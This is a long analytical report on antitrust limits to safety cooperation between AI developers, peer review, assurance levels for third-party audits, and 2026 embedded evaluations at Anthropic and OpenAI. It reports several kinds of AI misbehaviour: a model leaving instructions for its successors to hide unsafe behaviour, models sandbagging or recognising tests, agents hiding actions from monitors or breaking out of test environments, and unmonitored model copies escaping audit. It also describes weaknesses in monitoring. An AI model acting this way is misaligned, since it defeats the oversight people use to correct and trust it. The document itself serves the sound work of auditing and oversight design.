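The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce their industry's output. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies formed an illegal pact when their leaders publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, but say competitors may not agree to do so (The Indian Express, *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*). They also say they don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation.

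The suit concerns a slowdown, but some forms of peer review would raise the same issue. Swapping test results on models already on sale seems fairly safe, since it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Early access is riskier because rivals learn what a company is about to launch and when. If rivals could also block the launch, the scheme would look much like an agreement to limit output.

Competition lawyers disagree about how far the law lets developers cooperate on safety. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and that the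 law protects them. Roger Alford, once the division's second-in-command, warns that developers who agreed not to deploy certain safety measures could be accused of fixing quality, as carmakers were in Europe. The carmakers had worked together on emissions technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. Peer-review standards should therefore set a minimum that companies are free to exceed.

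Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. AI companies also sought a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mistral, a French developer, likewise accused established companies of using the moment to strengthen their position. Peer review does not need such a broad exemption. Official guidance on what reviewers may share, which Meserole has asked for, might be enough if each company kept the final decision on its own releases.

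### Reasons to delay or spare a rival

Developers that can raise an alarm just before a rival's launch have a reason to raise false ones, because a delay would help them. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 new models have a serious problem. Rivals flag all 10, but they also flag 18 of the 90 sound models. Only 10 of the 28 warnings are justified, and regulators would soon learn to ignore them. If rivals had to supply evidence that a neutral tester could reproduce, and false alarms fell to 2, 10 of the 12 warnings would be justified.

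Such a rule is more practical for AI than for a power plant, because a tester can often rerun the same scenario on the same model. It would have been particularly useful in a dispute between Musk and Altman, who have been fighting in court and on social media. Musk has said that they would set their differences aside if they had to talk, but few people would take SpaceXAI's word alone that an OpenAI model has a flaw.

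A rival's warning could also cost a developer's owners a lot of money. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), which cites Reuters. A warning that reduced that valuation by 1% would cost Anthropic's owners $20 billion.

Reviewers may also be too lenient. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a company that criticises a rival harshly can expect that rival to review it a few months later. Researchers also move between these companies, so reviewers may know the people they are judging or hope to work for them. Leniency is harder to detect than a false alarm because it leaves no claim to check. The auditee could test for it by planting hidden flaws in copies of its model. If a diligent reviewer finds such flaws 70% of the time, the chance of missing four in a row is below 1%, so a reviewer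 who reported none of the four would probably be careless or holding back.

### Who could do the reviewing

An AI review body could borrow staff from developers, as INPO does from utilities, but an OpenAI engineer who had inspected Anthropic would eventually take what they learned back to OpenAI. After a year's ban on product work, much of that knowledge would be out of date. But the ban would also deter ambitious researchers from the job, because they would spend that year away from the work they do best.

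Former developers, academics and security specialists could review companies without going back to work for a competitor afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommends drawing on neighbouring fields, especially cybersecurity, where companies have more experience of sharing threat information. Former employees would have to sell any shares in their former employers and regularly update their knowledge of how developers build models.

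A body with permanent inspectors would deal with more of these problems. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would test models before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reports that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices brokers. It also reports that Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Government oversight should lower the antitrust risk, and inspectors who don't work for a competitor have less use for a developer's secrets. But the companies that pay for the body could press for standards that suit them and burden newcomers.

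The Frontier Model Forum could host a peer-review body, since it already has the members and the legal arrangements. Meserole advises policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones. However, members might tell the Forum less if it also inspected them, so the inspectors should be separate from the people who receive voluntary warnings, as in aviation, where NASA rather than the FAA collects voluntary safety reports.

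The best arrangement would probably be a permanent team that brings in one or two current employees of rival companies for limited tasks. The review body would choose the reviewers, and the audited company could object only to a conflict of interest. The rivals' employees would watch how staff prepare and run dangerous tests, but only the permanent inspectors would see logs, training code or launch plans. The team would report to the audited company's chief executive and board. The company would decide whether to release the model, but the review body would tell a regulator about any serious problem the company had not fixed.

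Two developers could try peer review without waiting for a new institution. Each could send a few specialists, under a neutral team leader, to watch the other set up a cybersecurity test and to look for gaps in the isolation that might let a model reach the internet. The trial would be worth repeating if the visitors found problems that the host's staff had missed and the host fixed them before running the test.

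## How deep a third-party audit goes

An outside auditor that doesn't compete with a developer has little use for the developer's trade secrets, so letting it in is less risky than letting in a rival. But it knows less than a rival does about how such companies work. What it can conclude depends on what the developer shows it, how long it has and how much it checks for itself. The word "audit" can describe a week of sending questions to a model or a year spent with the company's logs and staff.

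*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the results would influence deployment decisions.

### Auditing the whole company

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes using a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Unintended system behaviour means harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as a model permanently deleting important files or resisting human control. Information security covers theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of AI systems. Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on chatbots and psychosis that AI causes or enables.

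The proposal compares these categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. They cover every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This comparison can't show whether the categories also cover disasters that haven't happened yet. The categories go further than developers' own policies, which, according to the proposal, fully cover only information security.

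An auditor could assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. The auditor might examine the best-known product while an internal research model has wider permissions. Someone might relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but contributes to harm in software that lets it take many actions in a row. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed.

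The lead auditor would therefore examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because large models need many chips. If a company can't account for what its chips were doing, it may be hiding something or may not know.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) think a finding should apply only to one defined service or decision process, with its version, users, safeguards and permitted uses on record, rather than to a developer or model family in general. A company could use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. This is good advice for a bank or hospital that buys AI, because the risk depends heavily on how it uses the model. It suits frontier developers less well, since an unreleased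 model can do damage before it has any customers or a stated purpose.

### Four levels of assurance

A company-wide audit can still be shallow. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much an auditor has checked and how much it has had to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor should detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
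| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results in the areas examined |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Every model in full; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
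| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced visits | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and hidden uses of models |

At AAL-1, a small team can do the work, but its conclusion soon goes out of date and applies to little beyond the system it examined. At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. It would probably need to bring in specialists, for example in biology or computer security.

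At AAL-3, auditors could examine everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it. Several auditors would take part, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them. At AAL-4, auditors would follow a standard from arms control and assume that the company will cheat wherever it can. They might have to assume this if the United States and China agreed on limits for AI and neither trusted the other to keep them.

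Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable when they wrote, and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. METR's 2026 pilot with four developers combined access to models with access to non-public information, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), who advised METR on the pilot. It assessed only the risk of losing control of a model.

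Brundage and his co-authors roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage is also an advocate of such audits. *The Launch of AVERI* introduces a non-profit he co-founded to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Even if the fees are several times higher, a developer may worry more about the time its staff would spend on the audit and delays to a release.

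### One claim at each level

A developer might state that nobody inside the company uses an unreleased model without monitoring. This is true only if the company knows about every unreleased model it has and every use passes through the monitoring system. For the monitoring to be meaningful, somebody must also respond to the alerts. A single counterexample would refute the claim, so an auditor has to search for one that even the company's managers may not know about.

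At AAL-1 the auditor would read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge and obtain a signed statement that staff follow the policy. It could also observe the monitoring of the one system covered by the audit. The auditor could then conclude that the company has a sensible policy and applied it to that system during three weeks in March. If a research team kept another copy of a model on separate machines, the auditor would probably not find out.

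At AAL-2, the auditor could pick 60 internal sessions at random from the company's computing records and check whether each one appears in the monitoring logs. If 2% of recorded sessions had escaped monitoring, the sample would have about a 70% chance of including at least one. The auditor would also ask researchers in several teams how they get access to new models. It could run a harmless session designed to trigger an alert and time the response. But the sample can include only sessions the company has recorded, and a team that bypasses the monitoring may well bypass the record-keeping too.

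At AAL-3 the auditor could compare the records with the hardware. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days, and the records account for 99% of those hours. A secret training run on 20,000 chips would use 14.4 million chip-hours, far more than the 720,000 unaccounted for. But an unmonitored copy of a finished model might need only 64 chips, or about 46,000 chip-hours, so the missing hours could hide 15 such copies. The auditor might still learn of them from interviews or internal messages, which it can also access at this level.

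The auditor would need AAL-4 to find a single hidden copy reliably. At that level, the chips would produce signed records of the software they run (hardware attestation). Inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a reward for reporting computing power the company had not accounted for. Separate audit teams would check the same facts independently.

AAL-2 is therefore probably enough if the main worry is carelessness, but no current audit could establish the claim if the developer were determined to hide something. An honest auditor would ask the developer to make a narrower, less impressive claim that an AAL-2 auditor could test, such as "Every session in our computing records from March to June went through the monitoring system."

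### Why querying a model is not enough

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to examine a model's internals and information about how the developer built it, not just query the model. The developer usually determines how deep an audit goes because, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, it decides who gets access and in what form.

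An auditor who sees only a model's answers can miss rare but dangerous ones. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, while a service that received a million such requests would produce it about 1,000 times. An auditor who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

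A model may also perform badly on a test because it is holding back. With deeper access, an auditor can briefly train a copy on the task to see whether the ability emerges, or check the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that more access can also correct overestimates of what a model can do, which evaluators may make when they have little time or information.

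Charnock, Casper and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest allows queries and provides minimal information, which might be enough for a small update to an existing model. The middle level adds a partial view of the internals and substantial technical information, and would suit a large jump in ability. The highest gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information, and would suit a model whose release depends on the audit's result. They wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice, which asks developers for "appropriate" access without defining it.

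Time also limits what an evaluator can do with its access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the same paper. A team in that position can run tests it has already prepared, but it has little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to repeat a test that produced a strange result.

Expectations for auditors' access have risen faster than ordinary practice since Casper and colleagues wrote. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) called for controlled access to internals and to the history of the training data. By April 2026, draft EU rules specified access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a developer's own employees can reach, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the change. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry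 group, is more cautious, describing third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators could still only query the models.

### Giving access securely

An auditor of a whole company needs several kinds of access, and each calls for different protection.

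| What the auditor examines | What it can learn | How the developer can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Whether ordinary or hostile prompts bring out dangerous behaviour | A temporary account that closes automatically |
| The model's internals | Whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a model holding back | An interface that runs the analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results |
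| Training records | What data and computing power went into a model | Monitored laptops, or a secure room at the company |
| Governance papers | Who approved a release and what they knew | A document room that records who opened which file |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Private meetings, arranged by a company liaison who doesn't attend |

Model internals are the hardest to share. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs can reveal its size and parts of its design. An auditor who receives a version of the model without safeguards could misuse it, and auditors who work for several developers might unintentionally pass ideas between them.

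One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer where the auditor can test the developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this from OpenMined, a non-profit, but only with small models not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time. Until the technology improves, most deep access will probably depend on locked rooms, monitored devices and contracts. In a project supported by Google, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has mapped the security risks of different kinds of access.

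Companies have some reason to be careful. Homewood and colleagues, who propose compliance reviews, cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count appears to cover third parties of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often auditors cause leaks.

The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, or the developer could train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model reproduced that text, they would have evidence that the developer had trained on the test.

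A developer may still refuse to show the auditor something. If it has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, a company with embarrassing records would be better off withholding them.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

A small evaluator can't easily insist on such terms alone when negotiating with a large developer. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, set out minimum operating conditions in a standard called AEF-1. METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes AEF-1 as a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and notes that METR staff contributed to it.

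AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues also cite it to support the principles that an evaluator's pay should not depend on the result and that the evaluator should choose the methods and decide what counts as success or failure. A company that chooses the test can often determine the result. For example, a developer might ask an evaluator to confirm that a model fails at 50 hacking exercises, when the evaluator would rather give the model better tools and see whether it then succeeds.

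Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1 as calling for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the question under study is sensible, because an evaluator may need only queries to learn whether a model gives bomb-making instructions, but may need to see its internals to learn whether it is hiding an ability. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. A developer could offer only queries and call them sufficient, and the evaluator would have to accept or decline the evaluation.

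AEF-1 governs the terms on which evaluators work, so a developer can satisfy it and still have poor safeguards. An evaluation that meets all its conditions may cover only one model and one danger. AEF-1 is probably most useful in negotiations, because an evaluator can point to a shared minimum instead of appearing to make special demands.

### Reviews of a developer's own safety framework

A narrower kind of audit takes its criteria from promises the developer has already made, so the auditor doesn't have to choose them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, had committed to such reviews.

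Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security firms, specialist AI auditors and evaluators such as METR as possible reviewers. Accounting firms know how to examine a company's procedures but may not recognise a weak test for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators are better at judging such tests but know less about examining procedures. For all but the simplest reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest that one of the four largest accounting firms work with an evaluator or other specialists.

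The reviewer could use the same four types of information as an internal auditor, from organisation charts to technical logs. It would then need a way to grade what it found. It could compare the company's conduct with the text of the framework, but frameworks often leave room for interpretation. It could instead turn each promise into specific controls and check whether the company has put them in place. It could also grade how well developed the processes behind the promises are, and compare each grade with a target.

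Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor all internal use of unreleased models. The reviewer could divide this promise into three controls: staff register a model before anyone uses it, all access goes through a system that keeps logs, and somebody reviews each alert within a day. If the first two are in place but alerts wait for a week, the reviewer can report which part of the promise the company has broken. A score of two out of three would be less useful, because a missing control may matter more than all the others together.

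Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of the review, which differ greatly in value:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluator | Accounting firm and specialists in relevant fields |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Adds procedures and staff interviews | Adds evidence of daily practice and technical records |
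| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to any work | Delay to some work until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay to some work until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

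The minimalist version could do more harm than good. An accounting firm might read some organisation charts, and the developer could then announce that it had been independently reviewed, without disclosing the result. The middle version seems a reasonable start, particularly since interviews could reveal problems that documents don't show. Research in other fields suggests that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Neither effect is certain to appear at an AI company.

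The main limit of this design is that a company can comply fully with a weak framework. If a framework promises monitoring only for models above a capability threshold, and the developer sets the threshold very high, a reviewer would have to report full compliance even if nobody monitored anything. A developer that misses a deadline can also extend it, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between tests, and then pass the next review. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed. Under such a rule, every developer could comply while safeguards weakened across the industry.

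Homewood and colleagues deal with this by separating compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risks. Adequacy is harder to judge because experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards work, which is a good reason to begin with compliance. But if compliance reviews become demanding and adequacy reviews never follow, developers will have an incentive to make vaguer promises, such as "We monitor internal use where appropriate," which is almost impossible to break. A reviewer could discourage this by publishing a list of every promise too vague to check.

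### When findings expire

Even a thorough audit describes a company that has since changed. With a new major model about every 110 days, a 90-day audit that began on release day would be finished only 20 days before the next model replaced the one it covered.

Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would check the fast-changing parts of a company more often than its governance. Filters, connected tools and the model's everyday behaviour can change from one day to the next, and only automatic monitoring can keep up with them. Brundage and colleagues would also have each training run, release or incident trigger a separate review. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, METR listed the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need.

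To check the claim about internal monitoring, a program could compare the list of running models with the list of monitored ones every hour and alert the auditor to any difference. Someone would have to be available to investigate, and they would start to ignore the alerts if too many were false alarms. The program would also have the same weakness as AAL-2, since it could compare only models that appear in the company's records.

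If a conclusion's conditions changed, it would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed it. Security certification and aviation already work partly this way. An airline or manufacturer has to apply for an amendment if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the terms of its approval. Kalkar and colleagues are stricter about what a finding covers. They want a new assessment for each updated version of a model, and they don't want a finding from one setting to carry over automatically to another.

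AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be before an auditor must look again. Auditors would never finish if every adjustment cancelled a finding, but a developer that decided which changes mattered could keep relying on an old conclusion for years. The developer and auditor should therefore agree on which events require another review before the audit begins, when neither knows the findings. For internal monitoring, these might include a new unreleased model, a new group of staff with access, a new data centre and any period when the monitoring system was off.

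## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, so they can notice changes to a system between audits. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in, with access close to an employee's. By early December one of the organisations OpenAI had chosen was publicly complaining about how little it could examine.

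### The case against testing only the finished model

Outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside checks of several traits, including the model's hacking skill and its tendency to deceive. Testers have to work fast because companies often give them only 10 to 14 days' notice, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR.

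Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach. It also warns that a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) could start running inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might never have found these instructions. OpenAI found and published them without an embedded evaluator, but outsiders can't tell how many similar findings a developer keeps to itself.

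Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as what staff do when the monitoring system flags something. Apollo Research (2026) also warned in May that outside tests become less informative when models recognise them, because a deceptive model could behave well only during the tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reading records of a model's ordinary work, when the model had less reason to suspect a test. The danger may not be immediate, however. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

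Developers can't prove a claim about training without revealing how they train, which gives them a reason to let outsiders into their training runs. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders do. But detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, takes different skills from building a model, and evaluators could develop those skills by working with several companies. Apollo thinks the reviews would work only if they became normal practice. It has an interest in that outcome, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it argued this.

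### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. He wanted leading developers to embed outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators itself. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, and that they would have "employee-like access".

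Neither man had defined that phrase precisely. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Critics objected to the choice because Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to businesses. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits.

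Anthropic promised broad access at the outset but acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. A promise to let evaluators speak with staff gives them less access if managers choose which staff they meet. Accenture could also see a great deal without being free to publish it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed at the end of September, commits the companies to much less than Altman had promised. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and they made a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Even a superficial review of a company's policies could satisfy that pledge.

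OpenAI later said its agreements with evaluators supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the announcement omitted Altman's pledge of 12 September, and he took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker commitment. Amodei has meanwhile moved on to legislation in his second essay, which, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, lists five things an AI law should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

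### Two investigations inside OpenAI

Evaluators had worked inside OpenAI before either pledge. METR and Redwood Research investigated July's Hugging Face breach. METR published the results on 26 August as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

An audit after an incident starts from a known failure, so investigators have to explain what went wrong rather than search a whole company for a problem. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes reading the transcripts of what the agents did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. If an agent broke into another company's server to improve its test score, for example, the transcript might show how it got in, and an engineer could explain why nobody stopped it. The training records might show that earlier versions had earned rewards for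 similar shortcuts, in which case closing one gap in the test environment would not prevent the next break-in.

This method depends on complete and truthful records. In October METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record AI activity as carefully as critical security systems. Post-incident audits also can't show how often similar failures go unnoticed. Their findings can, however, reach people with more power than the investigators. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the breach and on patterns across the industry. METR has since begun investigating the cases in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments into other organisations' systems.

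From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to carry out a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

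In three weeks, the two evaluators found serious flaws. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitoring system, and they found that OpenAI's coding agents might be able to get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked these repairs, the most important step of the audit, so nobody outside the company had confirmed them.

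The public also learned little about how the evaluators reached their conclusions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had deleted a server address or a major finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

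### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It is the most substantial public example so far of what an evaluator can learn from a company's internal data, although Anthropic says the work began well before its commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had examined a related question by reviewing Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, about the chance of a catastrophe from AI that automates research and development. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along similar lines. Such a review can improve a company's argument, but it starts from the evidence the company chose to include.

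For the November assessment, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models and the company's estimates of their progress. It also read the public and private versions of an August risk report.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the models' average score on a fixed set of tasks rose by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, for example, the rate of improvement would have doubled, but the models would not necessarily be twice as capable. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks with clear instructions and measures of success, in which case it would overstate progress on messier work such as choosing a research question.

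METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the research. It understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would slow progress within 12 months, but its view had changed during the assessment, and it said it might be missing some obstacles.

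The clearest audit finding was METR's conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer who had seen only the public report could not have established that.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including material behind METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR disclosed the removals and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

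Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

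The concern about a road map is reasonable, because a rival could copy a method that had doubled Anthropic's progress. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason, since it applies to nearly everything an auditor might want to publish about a frontier developer. Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial interest in what the report revealed.

Readers can check whether the released models' published test scores have risen faster, and they can read the August risk report, but they can't repeat the calculation for unreleased models or see the private data METR compared the report with. They have to trust METR about the doubling and AI's share in it. McCandlish's agreement helps a little, since he has seen the data and had some reason to play the acceleration down, but he is not independent. To make the conclusion more credible without publishing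 the road map, Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report in confidence and announce whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. The assessments differ a good deal from one another and from METR's earlier work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

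| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, August–October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could agents evade OpenAI's monitoring? | How fast are models improving, and how much does AI contribute? | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
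| Duration | 3 weeks | About 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Main evidence | Internal code and documents | Scores of unreleased models, internal estimates, risk reports | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Interviews with researchers | Employees authorised by OpenAI | Not specified in its published terms |
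| Public result | A broad summary | A report without most of the key evidence | Two reports, after redactions | One report, on released models only |
| Can the evaluator disclose that redactions affected the result? | Not independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest OpenAI project whose length and team size are public. Six people working for four months would have about 17 times as much working time as the two researchers had in the summer. The team wants to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under human control.

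OpenAI divides that question into four claims for Apollo to assess. The first two are that training did not encourage subversion and that strong tests do not bring it out. The other two concern whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies saved during training). It also promised training records, behaviour that its monitors had flagged, and access to researchers who could explain them.

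Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff is much more limited than an employee's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio.

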